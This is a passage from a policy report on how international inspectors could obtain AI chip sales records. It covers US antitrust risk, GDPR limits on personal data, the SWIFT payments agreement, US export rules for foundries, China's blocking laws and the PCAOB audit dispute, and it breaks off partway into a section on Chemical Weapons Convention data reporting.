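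### The 2026 fight over an AI exemption

Congress would have to decide whether to grant such a defence for chips. AI company leaders have recently discussed an antitrust exemption for safety talks. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety and suggesting that the government issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly replied the same day, broadly agreeing. Sam Altman of OpenAI added that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin safety work.

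Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued the companies. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The complaint relies largely on the public exchange of 12 September. It also cites a July statement by senior employees of several AI companies (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

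The plaintiffs object to companies taking what they call the "shortcut" of agreeing on "collective restraint". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Chipmakers that each obeyed a reporting law would not be making such an agreement, and reporting sales does not in itself reduce supply. A voluntary pact between chipmakers would be more open to an antitrust claim, especially if it included a promise not to supply certain buyers. Plaintiffs who win a US antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so even a weak claim may frighten a company's lawyers.

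Government officials have been skeptical of an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October the administration described the companies' request as an attempt to dig a moat against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

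Antitrust experts also mostly opposed an exemption, but they wanted the agencies to explain what companies may do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked its panel about an exemption, and only one of the seven respondents it quotes would accept one. One respondent warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought that regulators have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety. The Chamber is a business lobby, and a few selected answers may not be representative, but they suggest that an exemption would struggle to win support even from people who favour cooperation.

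Supporters of clearer rules reply that the present uncertainty does harm that is easy to miss. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the harm comes mostly from collaborations that companies narrow, delay or never begin, and lists semiconductors among the industries most affected. It cites a 2025 joint safety test by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models they had already released. Antitrust fears may have kept unreleased models out, but the companies also had secrets to protect, so the example is weak evidence. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks that AI companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

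A chip law modelled on the oil rules would also be an exemption written by Congress, so most of the Chamber's panel would probably oppose it. But officials would approve and supervise each plan, so the law might be easier to defend than the waiver Amodei proposed, which would not require the government to take part in the companies' talks. Without such a law, chipmakers could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The letter would not stop their customers from suing.

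## Does data-protection law apply to chip sales records?

Data-protection law protects people, unlike contract, trade-secret and antitrust law, which mostly protect businesses. Because most AI chips go to companies, it covers only a small part of the customer records, and inspectors could do most of their work without the personal data. When inspectors do need that data, a European company must have a legal ground for handing it over, and a foreign government's order alone is not enough.

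### Which records are about people?

Europe's main data-protection law, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), covers information about any living person who can be identified from it. It does not cover information about companies, including their names, legal forms and contact details. The GDPR therefore does not apply to a record that a French cloud company bought 20,000 chips for delivery to Marseille, but it does apply to the name of the manager who placed the order and to an email address containing that name.

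| What the record contains | Does the GDPR cover it? | Do inspectors need it to count chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's company name and registered address | No | Yes |
| Chip model, quantity, serial numbers and delivery date | No, if the buyer is a company | Yes |
| Address of the data centre | No, if a company runs it | Yes |
| Name and direct phone number of the buyer's contact | Yes | No |
| Signature on a delivery receipt | Yes | No, unless they suspect forgery |
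| Identity checks on directors and owners | Yes | No, unless they suspect a front company |
| Any order from a sole trader | Yes, all of it | Yes |

A sole trader runs a business without setting up a company, so a sole trader's chip order is information about a person. A few small resellers may be sole traders, but a buyer equipping a large data centre is unlikely to be one.

A seller could leave personal data out of the copy of its records that it gives inspectors, who could still count the chips. This would also follow the GDPR's rule that companies should use no more personal data than their purpose requires. Replacing names with codes would be less effective, because the seller could still look up who each person was, and the GDPR treats such data as personal. Emails and scanned contracts would take more work to redact than order tables, since names can appear anywhere in them.

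The GDPR also has geographical limits. It applies to the work of a company's EU offices, wherever the people in the records live. A German distributor must therefore protect the name of its contact at a Malaysian reseller, but Nvidia's American sales staff can generally ignore the GDPR when they record a sale to a Texan company. The law also covers sellers outside the EU if they offer goods to people in the EU, though it is unclear how far this applies to sales to companies.

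### When inspectors would need names

Suppose three new companies in different countries each buy 2,000 chips. Their names and addresses have nothing in common, but the sellers' identity checks show that all three have the same director. An inspector who saw only company data could miss that one buyer controlled all 6,000 chips. A delivery signature might also help the inspector, for example if the signer had never worked at the warehouse.

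An agreement could deal with this by leaving names out of regular sales reports and letting inspectors ask for particular names when they had a reason. That would fit the GDPR's preamble, which advises public authorities to request disclosure only occasionally, in writing and with reasons, and not to request an entire filing system.

However, the seller may not have checked the directors. A company cannot rely on its own legitimate interests to collect personal data unrelated to its business just in case the police want it later. The EU's highest court set this limit in a 2023 ruling, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of European privacy regulators, cites in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). If inspectors wanted every reseller to check its customers' directors, the safest course would be a law requiring it.

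### What counts as a legal ground?

A company in the EU must pass what the European Data Protection Board calls a two-step test before it sends personal data to a foreign authority. It needs one legal ground for disclosing the data and another for sending it out of the EU. A serious breach of the transfer rules can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

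Disclosure is easy to justify under the GDPR when an EU country's own government orders it. If French law required chip distributors to identify a suspicious buyer's directors to a French authority, a distributor could cite that legal obligation as its basis for doing so. The obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state, and that law must serve a public interest and be proportionate.

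Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's or authority's order for personal data can be recognised or enforced only if it rests on an international agreement with the EU or a member state. If BIS, the American export-control agency, ordered a German distributor to name its contacts at a Malaysian reseller, and no such agreement applied, the distributor would need other legal grounds for disclosing the names.

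The distributor would have few legal grounds for sharing the records. The European Data Protection Board considers consent usually inappropriate when an authority is exercising its powers, and the director of a front company would be unlikely to give it. The distributor could rely on its own interest in complying, but only in exceptional circumstances and after weighing that interest against the rights of the people named. It could then argue that the transfer was necessary for important reasons of public interest, but this exception is narrow and mainly covers occasional transfers. It might cover a single request about one suspected front company, but it would not cover a quarterly report that names everyone.

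Regular data transfers are already contentious in tax. Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps* reports that in October 2026 the leader of a group representing "accidental" US citizens urged the EDPB to confirm that its limits on large-scale, systematic transfers still apply to automatic exchanges of tax information. The leader made the request because draft EU legislation could suggest that they do not.

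The European Data Protection Board applies the same test to voluntary and compulsory requests, so a voluntary request is no easier to answer. Confidentiality clauses are different, because a subpoena often allows a company to disclose information that the clause would otherwise protect.

BIS could avoid Article 48 by ordering Nvidia in California to get the names from a European subsidiary. The EDPB accepts that Article 48 does not cover this, since the authority and the company that receives its order are in the same country. But the subsidiary would still need both a legal basis for disclosing the names and a ground for transferring them to California. A decision by the European Commission that the United States protects personal data adequately might supply the ground for transfer, depending on its scope.

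International inspectors would be in much the same position. Article 48 of the GDPR mentions only orders from countries, so it wouldn't apply to a treaty body's request, but the GDPR's other transfer rules also cover international organisations. To permit transfers under those rules, the European Commission could declare that the treaty body protects data adequately, or the treaty could include the necessary safeguards.

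Inspectors might also get names through a national authority, which would collect them from the seller and pass them on. The GDPR does not apply to member states' own activities under the EU's common foreign and security policy, or to national security. If passing names to a treaty body fell under either exemption, only the seller's disclosure to its own government would have to satisfy the GDPR. A court might reject this argument, and people would still have a right to privacy under other European laws.

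### What an AI agreement would have to contain

An agreement could supply both grounds, provided that EU states also passed the laws needed to carry it out. Together, the agreement and those laws would need to cover:

- **The duty to disclose.** They should state which companies must hand over which personal data, to whom and for what purpose, and how long the recipient may keep it.
- **Direct requests.** If inspectors are to write to companies themselves, the agreement has to allow it. Where an agreement provides only for cooperation between governments, the EDPB advises companies to refer the request to their own national authority. It knew of few agreements that allow direct requests, and the example it gave, a protocol on evidence of cybercrime, was not yet in force in June 2025.
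- **Safeguards.** The people named need rights they can enforce, independent supervision and a way to seek redress. The agreement must also limit whom the recipient may pass the data to, and protect sensitive data such as political opinions more strictly.

Redress may be the hardest part if the treaty body is immune from lawsuits, and the body would probably need an independent panel to hear complaints. The limits on sharing data further would also have to bind the member states, or inspectors could give a European's name to any government that asked.

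### The SWIFT case

Europe and the United States have already negotiated an agreement of this kind for payment records. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between banks. In 2005 it handled 2.5 billion of them, including 1.6 billion for Europe. The messages named the payer and the payee, and SWIFT stored a copy of each one for 124 days at both of its centres, one in the EU and one in the United States.

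After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began subpoenaing SWIFT's American centre for data to help it find terrorists' money. SWIFT complied with all 64 subpoenas it had received by late 2006. The subpoenas were very broad and covered even payments between banks inside the EU, but SWIFT negotiated some limits. It copied data into a "black box" owned by the US government, where Treasury officials ran targeted searches.

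The public learned of this from the press in June 2006. That September the Belgian privacy regulator found a "hidden, systematic, massive and long-term violation" of European data-protection principles. Two months later the EU's privacy regulators jointly published the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006), which gives the facts above and reaches a similar conclusion. (The EDPB has since replaced the Working Party.)

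SWIFT risked penalties in the United States if it refused to disclose the data. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that SWIFT had a legitimate interest in avoiding them but held that the rights of the people whose details were in the messages outweighed it. It also held that a duty under American law could not justify the disclosure, because any foreign government could then override European law by passing a statute. The regulators objected that people had given their details to make payments, not to help with terrorism investigations, and said that SWIFT should have transferred only specific data, case by case.

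The regulators thought SWIFT's private audits could not replace a public regulator. SWIFT had told the central banks that oversaw it about the subpoenas, but the banks did not consider data protection their responsibility. SWIFT strongly objected to the opinion in *Global solution needed to balance data privacy concerns with security* and complained that the regulators had turned down its repeated requests to meet.

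In 2007 the US Treasury published assurances about how it handled the data. An independent reviewer appointed by the European Commission checked twice and concluded that the United States was keeping to them.

From 1 January 2010, SWIFT stored its data in separate American and European zones instead of as two identical copies, so the Treasury's programme could continue as before only with the EU's agreement, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). A first version of the agreement was to apply provisionally from 1 February 2010, according to the Council of the European Union. The European Parliament rejected it because it had too few safeguards for civil liberties, the Associated Press (2010) reported.

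Parliament approved a revised text that July, and the European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010) took effect on 1 August. It works as follows:

1. The Treasury serves a request on SWIFT in the United States and sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency.
2. Europol checks that the request identifies the data clearly, shows why the Treasury needs it, is as narrow as possible and leaves out payments within the Single Euro Payments Area.
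3. Once Europol confirms this, the request is binding in both the EU and the United States. SWIFT must send the data, and the agreement treats it as having complied with all EU rules on the transfer.
4. The Treasury keeps the data apart from its other databases. It may search only for people or organisations that existing evidence links to terrorism, and it must delete unused data within five years.
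5. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can review each search as it happens and block it.

European authorities can ask the Treasury to run searches for them. People whose records are in the data can complain through their own country's regulator and go to court in the United States. Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice.

Many Europeans still disliked sending data to Washington in bulk. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2010) invited the Commission to propose, within a year, a way to extract the relevant data on EU territory. But the Treasury was still running the searches at the time of the 2022 review.

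### What did the reviews find?

The two sides reviewed the agreement six times between 2011 and 2022. According to the European Commission, European authorities used it more and more:

| Review held | Months covered | European requests for searches | Requests per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| October 2012 | 20 | 94 | 4.7 |
| April 2014 | 17 | 70 | 4.1 |
| March 2016 | 22 | 192 | 8.7 |
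| January 2019 | 35 | 402 | 11.5 |
| March 2022 | 36 | 508 | 14.1 |

The sixth review credited the programme with more than 58,000 leads for European investigators between 2019 and 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*. The number of leads is a poor guide to how many were useful, and 202 of the 508 searches found nothing. The European Parliament's *EU/USA Agreement* records that, after the fifth review, the Commission suggested that member states give Europol regular feedback on the value of the leads.

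These reviews were not fully independent. The EU team chose a random sample of searches to check, but its members had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the Treasury read the report before publication to identify secrets. The team also did not see it as its job to judge whether the agreement was a good idea. The sixth review took place about a year later than planned.

### What would carry over to chips?

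The most useful feature of the SWIFT arrangement for chips is the check on each request. A European office could examine an inspector's request for a director's name and then make it binding on the seller. Sellers would also want a clause like the one that protects SWIFT from liability, since without it a distributor might have to choose between disobeying the inspectors and disobeying its privacy regulator.

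Europol has an interest in approving the requests it checks, because it receives almost half of all the leads. An office checking requests about chips might be biased towards refusal if its government had hidden some chips. An AI agreement would therefore need a deadline for each check and a way to appeal against a refusal.

Requiring evidence against somebody before every search would work for names but not for chip counts, because inspectors have to add up all the sales to a country before they know whether anything is wrong. They need only company data to do that.

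Chip sales records should also be easier to negotiate over than SWIFT's messages because they affect far fewer people. The SWIFT messages covered the private payments of hundreds of thousands of EU citizens and could not have served their purpose without names. The personal data in a chip seller's records is mostly the work details of purchasing staff, and an agreement could leave nearly all of it out.

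The SWIFT agreement, however, was between allies with a common enemy, and even they stated in its preamble that it set no precedent for transfers of other kinds of data. A European government would probably be more reluctant to send names to a body whose inspectors included Chinese and American officials. Removing the names would not solve the problem everywhere, because China also restricts giving foreign authorities data that isn't about individuals.

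## Which state can compel a foreign chipmaker?

A state can pass laws about what people do abroad, but it generally cannot enforce them there without the other country's permission. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but held that they may not exercise their power on another state's territory unless international law allows it.

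US law can require a reseller in Singapore to keep records of the Nvidia chips it sells, but US agents cannot search the reseller's office on their own authority. When they visited Megaspeed in 2025, Singaporean officers accompanied them. A state that wants records from a foreign company needs something it can act on at home, such as a subsidiary, a copy of the data, or suppliers and customers the company does not want to lose.

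### Who can reach which company?

A company's home state usually has the most direct power over it. Other states have to find another route:

| Company | Home state | How another state could get its records | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, a chip designer | United States | China could order Nvidia's Chinese offices to disclose, or make disclosure a condition of doing business there | Those offices probably hold few records of sales elsewhere |
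| TSMC, a foundry | Taiwan | The United States can require reports in return for letting TSMC export chips made with American technology | TSMC's books list chip designers, not end users |
| A reseller | Singapore | The United States can cut off the reseller's supply of chips | A reseller that plans to disappear does not need more chips |
| Huawei, a chip designer | China | Germany, for example, could order Huawei's German subsidiary to disclose its own sales | Most of the records are in China, where the law restricts disclosure |

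An American court can order Nvidia to produce any document the company controls, wherever the document is. Nvidia would have to produce its sales ledger even if it moved the ledger to a server in Singapore. Because it controls its subsidiaries, it would have to hand over their invoices too.

The location of data matters more when the company is foreign, as when the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's American data centre.

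A subsidiary is a much weaker route to its parent's records. A US court could order the TSMC subsidiary that runs the company's Arizona factory to produce the subsidiary's own records, but a subsidiary usually cannot demand its parent's files. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a California court could not hear claims against the German carmaker Daimler over events in Argentina merely because Daimler's subsidiary sold cars in California. TSMC could make a similar argument against a subpoena for its whole order book in Taiwan.

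China has already used access to its market to impose conditions on Nvidia. When Chinese regulators approved an Nvidia acquisition in 2020, they required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In September 2025, they announced that Nvidia had violated the terms. China has also required chip companies to report to its market regulator every six months as a condition of approving mergers, so it could probably demand some customer records in the same way.

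Singapore can use its own police and courts against a reseller. In February 2025 it charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the machines. The United States can fine a foreign reseller without help from Singapore, but it would need extradition to put the owner on trial, as Avellar and Grunewald explain.

### How US export rules reach abroad

US export rules continue to apply to American goods after they leave the country. The foreign direct product rule extends them to many chips made entirely abroad. If a foreign factory uses certain American technology, software or equipment to make a chip, BIS can require a licence before anyone ships that chip to a restricted buyer or country.

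BIS extended this rule in 2020 to cover chips made for Huawei, then widened it in 2022 and 2024. The latest changes, in November 2026, kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule gives the United States considerable power over foundries, because they can hardly make advanced chips without American technology.

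The regulations also require people abroad who must keep export records to produce them when BIS asks. If a foreign company refuses, BIS cannot send agents to seize its records, but it can stop American companies from supplying that company.

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows how effective this threat can be. In 2017, ZTE admitted that it had illegally shipped American equipment to Iran. The following April, the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE because it had made false statements to investigators. Within weeks, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. To get the ban lifted, it agreed to pay another $1 billion and to accept BIS-chosen compliance monitors for ten years.

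ZTE gave in because it depended on American parts. Huawei has been under American supply restrictions since 2019 and has spent years building up Chinese suppliers, so a threat to cut off American parts would now be much less effective against it.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

Since 2025 the United States has used its export rules to make foreign foundries report on some of their customers. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) quotes a letter in which the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, alleges that Huawei obtained millions of AI chip dies (chips before packaging) from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company called Sophgo. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the diversion of TSMC's chips to Huawei as the weakness the foundry rule was meant to fix.

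The rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which took effect on 16 January 2025. It makes foundries presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip that needs an export licence. A foundry could originally overcome this presumption in three ways:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS approved 33 chip designers by name, including Nvidia, AMD and MediaTek. A designer could also count as "authorized" if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or one of certain other countries, had no Chinese parent company, and agreed to let the foundry report on it.
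- **A check by the foundry.** The foundry could confirm that the packaged chip had too few transistors to be a restricted AI chip. The basic limit was 30 billion.
- **A check by a packaging company.** One of 24 packaging and testing companies approved by BIS could confirm the number of transistors instead.

Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on their authorized designers. Each report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, and the name and quantity of each relevant product sold. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about warning signs, such as a customer that seems to be paying too much or a freight company listed as the final destination. BIS put the duty on foundries because only a few companies can make such chips, while many design them.

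A Taiwanese company has to give the US government the kind of customer information that TSMC refused to volunteer in 2021. BIS does not need to send anyone to Taiwan or win a court case there. Confidentiality clauses are also less of an obstacle, because the chip designer has agreed to the reports in return for easier access to the foundry.

The reports leave out approved designers such as Nvidia and AMD, so they miss most of the AI chips inspectors would want to count.

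For more than a year it was unclear whether the foundry rule still applied. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a related measure that required export licences for AI chips worldwide. In a letter the committee published in August 2026, Moolenaar warned that foundries might conclude they no longer had to check some designers outside China. But BIS had acted as though the foundry rule was in force that April, when *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved one of the rule's deadlines to the end of the year.

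The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed most of the doubt on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept and tightened the foundry rule. Designers based in China, Russia, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and some other countries, or with a parent company there, can no longer avoid a licence by relying on a transistor count. This leaves them only the trusted-designer route, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a South Korean technology newspaper.

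The quarterly reports may soon cover fewer companies. From 2027, a designer will count as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and that status will last 180 days. Once BIS approves a designer, the foundry no longer has to report on it.

The November rule, however, created another source of customer records. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. The exemption covers chips for American cloud companies' data centres in those countries. Under an agreement, the host states would declare these chips.

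### Laws that restrict disclosure

China has the strictest laws against giving records to foreign governments. Article 36 of its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids companies and individuals from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without the Chinese authorities' approval. The fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases, and the authorities can shut the business down. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar ban for personal data.

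These articles would cover Huawei's sales ledger in Shenzhen, though perhaps not a separate copy in Germany. They do not mention international inspectors, and it is unclear whether a treaty body counts as a law-enforcement agency. Both articles require the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests according to the treaties China has joined, so an AI agreement could provide a legal route to the records.

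China added to these laws in April 2026. New regulations let the Ministry of Justice declare that a foreign law or enforcement action reaches improperly into China's affairs and forbid people to comply with it (White & Case, *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations*). Companies can ask the ministry for an exemption. China can freeze the Chinese assets of foreign companies that help carry out the foreign measure, and a Chinese company that suffers a loss can sue in Chinese courts.

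If China's commerce ministry condemned an American demand for Nvidia's Chinese sales records, a Chinese customer might sue Nvidia for obeying it. The threat is credible because the ministry has already issued its first blocking order against US sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. A separate 2026 decree restricts supply-chain investigations inside China, RegFollower notes, so private auditors hired to trace chips there could also break the law.

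South Korea and Taiwan have narrower laws, which protect technology. South Korean companies must get government approval, or at least notify the government, before they export "national core technology", which includes some advanced chip designs and manufacturing processes. In Taiwan, a person who gives a foreign government trade secrets about core technology without permission can go to prison for up to 12 years. An invoice would not normally reveal how TSMC or Samsung makes a chip. But the companies might have to remove manufacturing details from their records, and a cautious lawyer would ask the government before the companies shared them.

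The European Union is more concerned with getting the same information than with stopping companies from disclosing it. Its Chips Act of 2023 lets the European Commission require chip companies to provide data on production capacity and disruptions once the member states have declared a supply crisis. Companies that refuse or mislead the Commission face fines of up to €300,000. If a country outside the EU asks a European company about its chip business, the company must tell the Commission, which can then request similar information. This duty appears in the article on crises, so it may not apply at other times.

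The Chips Act would not prevent a European distributor from answering an international inspector. Its crisis powers would not help inspectors much either, because they let the Commission use companies' answers only to manage a shortage.

### When two governments give opposite orders

American courts often order a company to disclose documents even when doing so would break another country's law. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), two French state-owned aircraft makers argued that a French blocking statute barred them from giving evidence about a plane crash in Iowa. The Supreme Court held that a foreign statute does not take away an American court's power to order disclosure. A judge should consider how important and specific the request is, where the documents come from, whether there is another way to get them, and each country's interests.

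The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit took a similar approach in 2019, in a case about three Chinese banks. American prosecutors believed that a Hong Kong company had used accounts at the banks to move more than $100 million for North Korea. They subpoenaed the records, and the banks replied that Chinese law required the request to go through the Chinese government. The court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against each bank, because the case concerned North Korea's nuclear weapons programme and a request through the Chinese government was unlikely to succeed.

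Two of the banks had accepted the authority of American courts when they opened branches in the United States. The third had no branch there, only accounts at American banks that it used for transactions in dollars. Congress had passed a law allowing subpoenas to foreign banks with such accounts, and the government can make American banks close the accounts if the foreign bank refuses to comply. No equivalent law covers foreign companies that buy American chips, but Congress could write one.

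Courts can also be more lenient. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court held that a Swiss company's case should not be dismissed for failing to produce documents that Swiss law kept secret, since the company had tried in good faith to produce them. In 1990 a federal appeals court in Chicago declined to make a Romanian state insurer disclose information that Romania treated as a state secret.

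A court order may not be enough if the foreign government controls the documents. In 1983, an American court fined the Swiss commodity trader Marc Rich & Co. $50,000 a day for withholding records from a tax investigation, and the Swiss authorities seized the papers to keep them in Switzerland. China could likewise seize Huawei's ledger to keep it in the country.

### The dispute over Chinese auditors

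The United States and China argued for more than a decade over a similar question, whether American inspectors could examine the work of Chinese accounting firms. Many Chinese companies sell shares on American stock exchanges, and Chinese firms audit their accounts. A 2002 US law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors, including foreign auditors, of companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read the working papers in which auditors record what they checked.

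China refused to admit inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, citing national sovereignty and state secrets. A 2013 agreement let the PCAOB request documents for particular investigations, but not carry out regular inspections. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, began proceedings against Chinese auditors that had withheld documents it wanted for fraud investigations. The auditors replied that they could go to prison in China if they complied. An SEC judge suspended four of them for six months in 2014, but they appealed, and in 2015 they settled for $500,000 each.

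After the Chinese coffee chain Luckin admitted in 2020 that it had invented about $300 million in sales, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law that December. According to the SEC, the act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign government is preventing full inspections. If the obstruction lasted three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in the shares of companies that used the affected auditors.

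In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. It reported that the Chinese authorities would not grant access without a cooperation agreement, but kept taking positions that prevented one from being concluded or fully carried out. Hundreds of Chinese companies then faced removal from American exchanges.

The two sides signed a protocol on 26 August 2022. PCAOB staff inspected audit work in Hong Kong from September to November, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB’S Vacating 2021 Determination Under HFCAA Lowers the Risk of Delisting* (2022). They chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. TMTPost reports that the inspectors could see complete working papers and keep information as needed.

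By its own account, the PCAOB chose which witnesses to question, but China's securities regulator arranged for them to appear. For some sensitive information, such as personal details, the inspectors agreed to "view-only" procedures, which let them read the material but not take it away. The PCAOB had already accepted similar procedures in some other countries.

On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its 2021 finding. It said that only the leverage from the 2020 law had made this possible, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. The PCAOB had to repeat the assessment every year, and Congress soon shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

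The inspections seem to have been real. In reports published in May 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined, which would be surprising if China had shown it only well-prepared files. That November it fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

American officials still have doubts. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told the Senate Banking Committee that new PCAOB members would examine whether competent auditors really had robust access (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior regulators in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). The American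 side reaffirmed that it would not lower its standards in China, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). So the arrangement had survived for four years, and inspections were taking place on the mainland as well as in Hong Kong.

China agreed to the inspections because its companies wanted access to American investors, which suggests that this kind of pressure can overcome a blocking law. But companies could avoid inspection by leaving American exchanges. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. Huawei has no American listing to lose, and American supply restrictions already apply to it. China would probably want something else in return for Huawei's records, such as access to Nvidia's.

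### What would a treaty change?

Under an AI agreement, each government would order its own companies to report, so no state would have to compel a company abroad. The United States would order Nvidia, Singapore would order its resellers and China would order Huawei. Each government could also give any approval that its blocking laws required.

The agreement would have to specify which state collects the records of a company that operates in several. The state where a chipmaker has its headquarters could collect records of the whole group's sales, while every state also collected records from the sellers and importers on its territory. Some sales would then be reported twice, which would help inspectors. If a Singaporean reseller sold 5,000 chips to a Malaysian data centre, for example, both states should report the sale, and a difference between the reports would show that somebody had made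 a mistake or lied.

Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would need a special arrangement, because China regards it as Chinese territory and would object to it joining an agreement as a state. There is a precedent for such an arrangement, as the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a member. The United States could also pass on what it learns from foundry reports, but China would have to trust that the reports were complete.

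### If the seller's home state does not cooperate

If Singapore stayed out of an agreement, resellers there could buy chips from member states and resell them without reporting the buyers. Members could respond by refusing to supply any reseller that did not show inspectors its customer records. They could also pressure Singapore itself. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the new controls with import restrictions and tougher export licensing. Such threats could work well against a country whose resellers depend on foreign chips, but not against China if it relied on Huawei's chips.

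A state could also join and then help its companies falsify their records. Inspectors could check Huawei's exports against foreign buyers' records, but not its sales inside China, where the government could make both the seller and the buyer change their invoices to match.

Inspectors could still look for evidence from Huawei's foreign suppliers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each Huawei chip needs eight stacks of memory and that South Korean companies report selling Huawei 6.4 million stacks. That is enough for 800,000 chips, so if Huawei's records listed only 600,000, inspectors would ask what had happened to the other 1.6 million stacks. This check would become less useful as China made more of its own memory, and eventually inspectors might have to rely on counting chips in data centres.

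Chinese inspectors worried about false American records could similarly compare Nvidia's total sales with TSMC's output.

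## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention protect company data?

Since 1997, governments have collected data from their own companies for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Only four states remain outside the treaty. OPCW inspectors visit ordinary factories because some chemicals used in weapons also go into products such as inks and pesticides. They had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

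The Chemical Weapons Convention protects customer lists mainly by not collecting them. For most controlled chemicals, a company reports what kind of buyer it sold to, or which country it exported to, but not the buyer's name. A chip agreement could copy much of this system, but it might have to require buyers' names.

### From the plant to The Hague

The treaty divides the chemicals it controls into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Schedule 2 lies between them and is the closest match for AI chips, because companies trade its chemicals legitimately but the plants that handle them are risky enough to need regular inspection.

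One Schedule 2 chemical is thiodiglycol, which ink makers use and which is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a British company makes 40 tonnes of it in a year, sells 25 tonnes to British ink makers and exports 15 tonnes to Germany. Its data would travel as follows:

1. The company enters its figures in a secure online database. British law obliges it to answer.
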